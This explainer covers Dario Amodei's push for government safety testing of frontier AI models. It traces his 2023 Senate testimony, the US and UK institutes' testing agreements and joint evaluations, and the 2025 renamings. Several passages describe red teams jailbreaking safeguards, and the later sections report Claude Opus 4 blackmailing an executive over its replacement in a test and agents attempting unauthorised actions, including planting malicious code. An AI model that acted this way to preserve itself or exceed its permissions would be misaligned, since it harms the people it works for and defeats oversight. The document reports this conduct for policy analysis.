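# Dario Amodei on government testing of frontier AI models

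## Amodei's 2023 request to the Senate for safety tests and NIST funding

Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He previously worked at OpenAI. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should be able to test the most capable AI models for dangers to national security, and he made this case to the US Senate in July of that year.

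His proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Claude 2, which Anthropic launched in the month of the hearing, was a frontier model then but is far from one now. Pre-deployment testing means checking a frontier model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers examine what the model can do without them, for instance whether it can supply the hard parts of a recipe for a pathogen. They also try to break through the safeguards to see whether an ordinary user could get the same help. A common method is red teaming, in which the testers play the attacker.

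The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce. It develops standards and runs technical tests, but does not license products or order them off the market. Later in 2023 the department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST, and in 2024 Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It took a third name in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical-weapons risks.

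Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the government, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety, with a mission to minimise surprise from rapid advances. Neither institute existed when Amodei testified in the summer of 2023, so his requests concerned NIST itself.

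### The forecast and the biology study

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called those commitments unspecific and unenforceable and wanted to write binding law (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

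Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began with how fast AI was improving. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together, his figures imply that power was growing about six- to twentyfold a year, or at least thirtyfold over two years. He concluded that policy had to aim at the systems that would exist in two or three years.

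Amodei then sorted the risks by date. Short-term risks were already present or about to arrive, and included bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction. Long-term risks came from autonomous systems, which might escape human control and, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei called these long-term dangers "at least potentially real" but thought they were too abstract for direct policy and that work on nearer risks would serve as practice. He asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, above all those involving biology.

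His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with outside biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in a textbook, and this scarcity protects the public. Amodei reported that AI systems could already supply some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards from developers, they would fill in all the missing pieces and give many more people the technical means for a large-scale attack.

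Anthropic described the method a day later in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The experts spent more than 150 hours with the model, through a secure interface that lacked the monitoring tools of the public version. They learned to jailbreak it, which means using prompts to get around its training. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was rare in most areas of biology but more common in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic judged the model's advantage over the internet alone "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also found that changes in training and added filters reduced the harmful output, and it built both into the public model.

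Outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, though Amodei offered senators a private briefing. The company also listed among its future experiments a very important measurement of how much faster a person reaches a harmful result with a model than with a search engine. The forecast thus rested on expert judgement, the observation that bigger models did better, and the assumption that this trend would hold.

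### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei made three recommendations. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the trained models on company servers. He wanted developers to protect those models under stringent cybersecurity standards. His second recommendation was a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models, and the third was public money for the science of testing.

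Amodei explained the testing regime by comparing AI to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill if people design or use them badly. Developers would have to test a model at regular checkpoints during training, to catch dangerous abilities before training went much further. The model would then have to pass a set of tests before it was released to the public or paying customers. Tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse would come first, because those dangers were both near and severe. The same regime could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, and could begin to be used to measure whether an autonomous system could escape control.

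Some companies had already agreed to do this kind of testing under the voluntary White House commitments. Amodei wrote that legislation could go further by making the tests compulsory for all models and barring companies from deploying any model that failed to meet certain standards. He acknowledged that strict standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because developers had trouble controlling AI systems even when they prioritised safety. He added that a slowdown might be necessary, but hoped that companies would instead race to become the first able to deploy the next systems safely.

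In his spoken statement, Amodei asked for tests by third parties and by national security experts in government, rather than leaving all testing to developers. In writing, he called it natural for both groups to take the lead where they had specialised expertise. The biology study illustrates the need for this expertise, because a language-model engineer cannot easily tell a harmless answer from a missing step in a weapons programme. Somebody must first define which information is dangerous and how an attacker would combine it. Anthropic pointed out that national security communities already had this knowledge. It also wanted new, impartial third parties to run the evaluations, with protections for the sensitive material produced. When Blumenthal asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers, Amodei agreed that they needed a very high level of expertise.

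He was less definite about who would enforce the result. In his written testimony, he suggested NIST to oversee the process. At the hearing, he called himself agnostic between creating a new agency and expanding the powers of existing ones, while Bengio and Russell both argued for a new one. The choice matters more than his answer implied, because NIST does measurement, and enforcing a pass requirement takes the power to block a release. Amodei cared more about the date, and told the subcommittee to aim for 2025 or 2026.

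### Why the request came with a budget

The third recommendation supports the second. Amodei described the science of testing AI systems as "in its infancy", far behind the testing of airplanes and automobiles. He said it was not easy to discover all of a model's bad behaviours without first deploying it broadly, which is what creates the danger. If the government could not measure the risk, he told Blumenthal, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He therefore asked Congress to fund both measurement and research on measurement. He chose NIST because its mandate is measurement and evaluation. He also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public programme that could fund such research in the public interest, without ties to a company.

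Anthropic had put a figure on part of this in April 2023, in a company memo that does not carry Amodei's name. *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) asked Congress for $15 million more than NIST's AI programmes had received in fiscal year 2023, and for 22 additional staff positions. Those totals included the $5 million and about 11 positions that NIST had already requested, so Anthropic was adding $10 million and 11 positions. The new posts would have doubled the agency's AI staff.

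The company's main reason was that government capacity had not grown as the technology advanced. By its reading of past budgets, Congress had last fully funded NIST's AI request for fiscal year 2020. Staffing had levelled off from the start of 2022, and funding a year later. With more money, NIST could catalogue existing evaluations, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It could also run a central testbed for language models, modelled on its long-running tests of face recognition systems. Developers could use the testbed to catch risks before release and compare their systems with the state of the art.

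Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the post that accompanied the memo, called accurate measurement a prerequisite for effective regulation. It described the funding plan as "shovel ready", but not a cure for every risk. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work at the time, told VentureBeat that the country could carry out the plan at once without doing anything "too wild" (*As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*). The memo's testbed was voluntary, but in his testimony three months later Amodei called for a test that developers would have to pass.

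The government slowly adopted parts of the April plan. In July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Funding stayed modest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

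### Could a pass-or-fail rule have worked in 2023?

Amodei's second and third recommendations are in tension. If testers could not yet determine what a model could do, a law could hardly make its release depend on their findings. Also in 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, its advice to a Commerce Department agency, that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating the advanced systems of the day, let alone later ones. In January 2026, NIST still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

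At the hearing, Amodei acknowledged the limits of testing. He predicted that tests would at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, clear a model that later proved unsafe, and he agreed that regulators would need a way to recall or modify it. He also wanted rules that regulators could update with new findings, much as aviation authorities learned over time what makes planes crash. His deadline of 2025 or 2026 left two or three years for the research.

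In 2023, a rule could have stopped a model that plainly failed a safety test, but it could not have certified that the others were safe. If testers get a model to lay out a dangerous procedure, they have shown that it has the ability, and a panel of experts could have done that at the time. If they get nothing, they have shown much less, because a cleverer prompt or another month of work might have succeeded. A requirement that every model pass would therefore have rested on the examiners' judgement, which companies would have had fair grounds to dispute.

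Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, proposed a more gradual plan to another Senate subcommittee that November. He wanted Congress to require red teaming from developers whose models carried significant dual-use risks, which come from knowledge that serves both research and weapons. An agency would audit the models, then report to Congress on the new powers it would need to act when one failed. This order suits a young science better, because auditors would learn what a failure looks like before Congress wrote the penalty into law. It would also leave the public without the protection of those powers in the meantime, and Amodei's forecast implied there was little time. Amodei later prioritized transparency rules, before returning to compulsory testing in 2026.

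### The forecast against later evidence

The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The evidence is strong in cybersecurity, where Amodei had suspected that similar misuse might be possible. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and rated it above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

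Amodei's prediction about biology is harder to assess. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. This happened within the period Amodei had predicted, but being unable to rule out the danger does not show that the model fills in "all the missing pieces". Testers would have to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps a person do beyond what they could manage without it. The method is still under discussion. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment as a first public draft on 24 November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February 2027.

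## The 2024 testing agreements and the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Within months of Amodei's Senate testimony, governments began building some of the capacity he had asked for. In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where political leaders met the heads of AI companies. On the second day, Britain launched UK AISI, whose first task was to set up systems for testing new models before launch. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes a statement from Amodei, who called "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models critical to managing their risks. He expected the institute to promote independent evaluations and looked forward to a close partnership with it.

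At the summit, Amodei explained Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules for its own models that the company had published that September. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* describes them as if-then rules. If a model shows certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic will neither deploy it nor train a stronger one until particular safeguards are in place. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASL). ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, which did not yet have truly dangerous abilities. ASL-3 would begin when a model became operationally useful for catastrophic misuse, such as in biology. Anthropic had to test often because nobody could predict when a particular skill would appear, even though overall progress was predictable. Amodei compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might suddenly develop a dangerous power.

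He described such policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Companies would write the first rules and try them out, and governments would turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight. He set no date for this at Bletchley, although in July he had asked Congress to make tests compulsory by 2025 or 2026.

### The British test of June 2024

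Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. UK AISI had already tested a near-final version and shared its results with US AISI, under a partnership the two institutes had announced that spring. Anthropic disclosed the test in its launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so far given UK AISI models.

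Anthropic's policy did not require a full evaluation, because the new model's increase in effective computing power over its predecessor was too small. The company tested it anyway, as practice for later and more capable models. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives the company's ASL-2 rating of the model but none of the British findings.

### What the August 2024 agreements provide

US AISI gained its own access on 29 August 2024, when it announced testing agreements (voluntary memoranda of understanding) with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement sets up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.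 The institute, working closely with UK AISI, planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

The announcement doesn't require a company to wait for the results before releasing a model, nor does it give the institute the power to delay or stop a release. NIST published it without the memoranda, so outsiders can't tell from it how long the testers have, how much access they get or which models count as major.

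FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the agreements went further than the voluntary safety commitments 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because government staff could now examine the models. They were still much weaker than a law. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that carried penalties and still needed the governor's signature. OpenAI had written to lawmakers with concerns about the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreements, posting that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Anthropic backed the bill, but the governor vetoed it, according to Hays's (2024) *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*.

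### The joint test of October 2024

The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the same name on 22 October 2024. They had access for a limited period before the release, during which they gave Anthropic their initial findings. They published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. This was the first time the institutes had published results from parallel pre-deployment tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

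Each institute ran its own tests, and together the tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the methods. In some tests the model answered questions, and in others it worked as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. At each step, the model read the task and a record of its earlier steps, then proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command on an isolated virtual machine and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or reached the step limit. Experts also watched the model work, and red teams attacked its safeguards.

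For comparison, the institutes ran many of the tests on the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The public could already use all three, so a large lead by the new version would have been a sign of new risk. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that they had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models. This made the institutes less likely to miss a jump in ability, but it also made the results unfair as a ranking of products.

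In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also answered. It ran five of the eight categories, or 1,166 questions. The model did clearly worse than the experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and did slightly better on DNA and protein sequences, where it could use bioinformatics software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. The LAB-Bench questions concerned ordinary research and left out knowledge of biological weapons, so they only partly tested for the danger that Amodei had described to the Senate. The institutes suggested that studies of people doing laboratory work with AI help would be more informative.

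For cybersecurity, both institutes set capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, since an attacker who can see whether an attack worked can try again. UK AISI's experts graded their challenges by the skill each one required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. All the models failed three challenges that the experts had placed at a higher level.

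The main scores in cybersecurity and software that US AISI and UK AISI published were these:

| Institute and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK AISI: 29 cyber challenges, non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI: 14 cyber challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
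| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

On the machine-learning tasks, 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. Some gaps in the table amount to a single challenge. The upgraded model solved five of the 14 apprentice challenges, and the best comparison model solved four. Of the 40 American challenges, the upgraded model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

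Both institutes found that they could routinely get around the version of the built-in safeguards they tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

### What the scores can establish

US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial because they had tested a narrow set of domains in a short time. They expected users to get more out of the model, and to defeat its safeguards more thoroughly, than the testers had. The institutes had also spent much less on running the model than it would have cost to have people do the same work, so a determined user could afford many more attempts.

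Such a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails with the tools and time the testers had might still be capable of the task. In the biology tests, the model scored well below the experts on DNA and protein sequences without software tools, but above them with tools. Had US AISI tested it only without tools, it would have wrongly reported this area as a weakness. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for October 2024 reports a similar effect in the company's own tests of how well the model operated a computer. The success rate rose from 14.9% to 22% with a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps instead of 15.

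A model may solve a public challenge by remembering the answer from its training data. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately, partly to reduce this risk. Solving a challenge differs from carrying out a real attack, and the institutes did not guarantee that their challenges matched how attackers work. To estimate the danger, a government would also need to know who might misuse the model and what defences they would face.

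The institutes used the same approach in their report on OpenAI's o1 model that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), but covered three domains and left out safeguards.

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

On 20 November 2024, the day after the joint test results came out, Amodei spoke in San Francisco at a summit on AI safety that the US Commerce and State Departments were hosting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports that, in answer to a question, he said "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", for Anthropic as well as its competitors.

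His main reason was that no one was verifying whether companies followed their safety policies, including Anthropic's RSP. "They just said they will," he said. Public attention and employees' concern had created some pressure, but he did not think it would be enough. At Bletchley he had relied on Anthropic's internal accountability. Its board had adopted the RSP as a formal directive, and the board answered to the Long Term Benefit Trust, a panel of experts with no financial stake in Anthropic. A year later he wanted explicit requirements from outside the company.

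Testing models would address only part of this concern. The institutes had measured what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, not whether Anthropic had kept to its policy. Checking compliance would require auditing the company, as Amodei had proposed in both of his 2023 speeches.

He was also worried about time, because he believed that AI systems able to outperform the smartest people could arrive as soon as 2026 and that risks that were still hypothetical could become real very quickly. He told the summit that compulsory tests would be necessary within a year or a year and a half (Miller, 2024, *Mandatory testing of AI systems needed soon, Anthropic CEO says*), or between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, close to the deadline he had given the Senate.

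At another San Francisco event the same day, Amodei said that current models were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk, Hays reported. He expected this to change with agents, which would be harder to control than chatbots. His request for a law was consistent with this view, because a legislature has to start well before a rule is needed. But the request was politically difficult because the models of the day did not yet present the dangers the law would address.

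Amodei cautioned that testing rules had to be flexible because the technology was changing so fast, and that the legislative process was imperfect even at the best of times. He spoke of "a very difficult socio-political problem". Bloomberg's account doesn't include any comment from him on who would set the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

### Do voluntary tests let companies set the terms?

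A company that volunteers for a test can decide how thorough it is, when it happens and whether to repeat it. Critics raised the general problem early. The Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* recounts an article, written around the time of the Bletchley summit, in which Max von Thun and a co-author urged governments to legislate more effectively and not let large technology firms take the lead.

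A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, made a more specific complaint about the June 2024 test. It inferred that UK AISI had received only very shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. Refusals can mask a model's abilities during testing, so Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers without them. Testers with only shallow access could easily miss abilities that users would later find. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence about what the institute received, but the critic had to guess because neither side had published the terms of access.

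Better evidence for the objection came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving UK AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, as Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times.

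Weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of which involved the previous model, Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found no explanation for why the institute could test Mythos 5 but not its successor, and nothing shows that the institute's findings were the reason. The institute had no right to examine the new model before release, even though it had just found a serious problem in the previous one.

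Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that it produced the skill and trust that a law would need. In 2023 Amodei called the science of testing immature, and governments had few people who could test models. The joint test let the institutes find faults in their own methods, try out a biology test with software tools and publish the details for other scientists to criticise. Trust also led to more access. Anthropic says that by September 2025 it was giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. Ticong adds that Anthropic used the researchers' findings to change its defences. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but is less likely to get engineers to explain where they think the weak points are.

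Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, argued in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) suggests that the institute gives governments a way to bring technical knowledge into their decisions. This is a good argument for starting with voluntary tests but a poor one for keeping them voluntary once the institutes know how to test. Amodei himself had stopped relying on this argument by November 2024.

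Governments could also restrict testers' access to models. Later in September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report that Kelly (2026) covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House had dropped the request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the institute would keep its pre-release access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. An American law that made testing compulsory would not by itself protect that access, because it could require companies to submit their models only to American testers, and the British institute might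 still have to wait for permission.

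## The renaming of the two institutes in 2025 and Anthropic's response

Britain renamed its institute less than three months after Amodei, speaking in San Francisco, called for compulsory tests, and the United States renamed its own in June 2025. Both governments kept testing voluntary and put national security first. Anthropic's main request on testing that year was that the US government keep and fund its institute.

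### Britain drops "safety" from the name

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also hoped a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so that more businesses would use it and the economy would grow.

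Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although the government also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The two statements are compatible for the testing of frontier models, because the 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not covered bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision more fully in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such an institute to deal with them. His department would handle bias through other programmes. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to people misusing them. The British use of "security" therefore still covered the loss of control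 that Amodei had placed among the long-term risks in 2023. The letter does not fully support the headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national cyber security agency. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Anyone can download an open model, so the institute can test one without its developer's consent, though usually only after release.

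The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems have dangerous cyber vulnerabilities. The government had described the partnership as a way of assessing risks, but research into what a model can do for an attacker could also show what it can do for an army.

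On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and science. A separate government unit, Sovereign AI, had negotiated the agreement. Amodei's comment in the press release was mostly about how Claude could help government agencies. He also said Anthropic would "continue to work closely with the UK AI Security Institute" on evaluating AI, using the new name without passing judgement on it.

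### The US institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more combative in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant in the institute's case, since its testing agreements were voluntary. In an opinion article the next day, Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to free innovators from them.

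The list of tasks beneath the quotation kept much of the old institute's work. CAISI would stay inside NIST, develop guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording allows for other risks but favours those that can already be demonstrated. The department did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had kept among the British institute's concerns.

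Many of the duties the department added concerned foreign competition. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI, and search adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave. The department also wanted it to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The same office would thus examine American companies' products and defend those companies' interests abroad, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing results.

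### Amodei's own statements in 2025

Amodei does not appear to have publicly praised or criticised either renaming. He came closest on 10 March 2025, between the two renamings, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Explaining what Anthropic wanted from the Trump administration, he said that the American institute was "probably misnamed". He said the word "safety" made it sound like "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for work such as content moderation, when its real job was to measure national security risks. He added that Anthropic had no opinion on exactly where the government did this work or what it called it, but that the function seemed very important.

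Amodei had in effect accepted a new name in advance, but for nearly the opposite reason to Lutnick's. He thought the old name hid the institute's security work, while Lutnick alleged that officials had used security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

In the same talk, Amodei again said that testing needs national security officials, because they know what terrorists can already do and can judge how much a model would add. He also wanted the institute to examine models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, especially if Americans were using them. As in 2023, he warned that testing before release could not reveal everything a model might do.

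A month earlier, after the international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic had published a statement from Amodei that called the event a missed opportunity. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. He also wanted them to "facilitate measurement" of cyber, weapons and autonomy risks, including by third-party evaluators, but he did not name any institute.

His later statements moved to other subjects. In June, within days of Lutnick's announcement, he wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) quotes his warning that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast". In October, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* to what he called inaccurate claims about the company's positions. He listed areas where it agreed with the Trump administration,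 including energy supply, defence work and the White House's AI Action Plan. He did not list CAISI, though it would have fitted well.

### Anthropic's requests to keep and fund the institute

Anthropic (2025) made more specific proposals than its chief executive. Four days before his talk, it sent them to the White House science office, which was collecting ideas for the Action Plan. It asked the administration to "preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce" and build on the testing agreements. The company wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the defence and intelligence agencies. It also asked for staff who understood both security and AI, and for access to classified computers, where testers could run a model without exposing their methods.

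To show the need for government testing, Anthropic pointed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that February. The company said that the model had made "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that it had validated this finding in voluntary exercises with both institutes. It also described DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download and which no testing agreement with American companies would cover. In Anthropic's assessment, R1 was not yet dangerous in itself, but it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's malicious intent was obvious.

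Anthropic was more cautious about compulsory testing than Amodei had been in November. Unlike him, it set no date for introducing it. It wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather this evidence.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, spoke for the company after the American institute was renamed. On 25 June, he told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Anthropic was "heartened" by the news that CAISI would continue voluntary agreements and evaluations (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He asked Congress to invest in CAISI and reassured the committee that Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models.

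Clark wanted CAISI to look beyond weapons and hacking. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, and he asked for federal capacity to study such cases. He acknowledged that the scenario was extreme and artificial, so it is debatable whether it counts as one of Lutnick's "demonstrable" risks.

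Clark's longest argument concerned DeepSeek. Anthropic had tested the May 2025 version of R1 with 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and it refused to answer four. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The gap is large, but the Claude models still did not refuse about half the questions, and Anthropic chose the questions and was comparing its own models with a rival's. Clark's conclusion points to a better arrangement, in which the government writes and runs its own tests and keeps them confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them.

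He also conceded that some risks are difficult to test for and concluded that the country needed AI developers it could trust. That conclusion fits poorly with Amodei's argument in November that a law was needed because nobody verified the companies' promises.

The White House published its Action Plan in July. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for CAISI, urged further investment and suggested that the centre focus on "the most unique and acute national security risks". Anthropic regretted that the plan did not do more to make companies report on their safety testing.

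In September, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) went further and asked Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. Lutnick had remade the institute by announcement, and a statute would make it harder for a later secretary to do so again or close it. Clark supported the "renewed mission" to test adversaries' systems. Anthropic evidently regarded CAISI as the same institute under the same agreement, since Clark wrote that the company had signed its August 2024 agreement with "the U.S. CAISI", a name the institute did not get until ten months later.

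### Testing under the new names

The testing continued. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with both institutes before and after release, including attacks on the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that led the company to repair and partly redesign those safeguards. Opus 4 came out shortly before Lutnick's announcement and Opus 4.1 shortly after.

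On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Allowing classified testing meets one of Anthropic's requests from March 2025, at least on paper.

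CAISI had also renegotiated its existing agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's announcement does not specify which terms changed. It still refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a company remained free not to fix a fault it was told about.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is good evidence that the work continued after the renaming, but poor evidence of its quality, because NIST did not break the total down by company or depth, and a quick check counts as much as a month of red teaming. In late 2024, outsiders could read and dispute the methods and scores in the two institutes' joint reports. By November 2026 the American institute had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News.

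### Did Anthropic change its argument to suit the administration?

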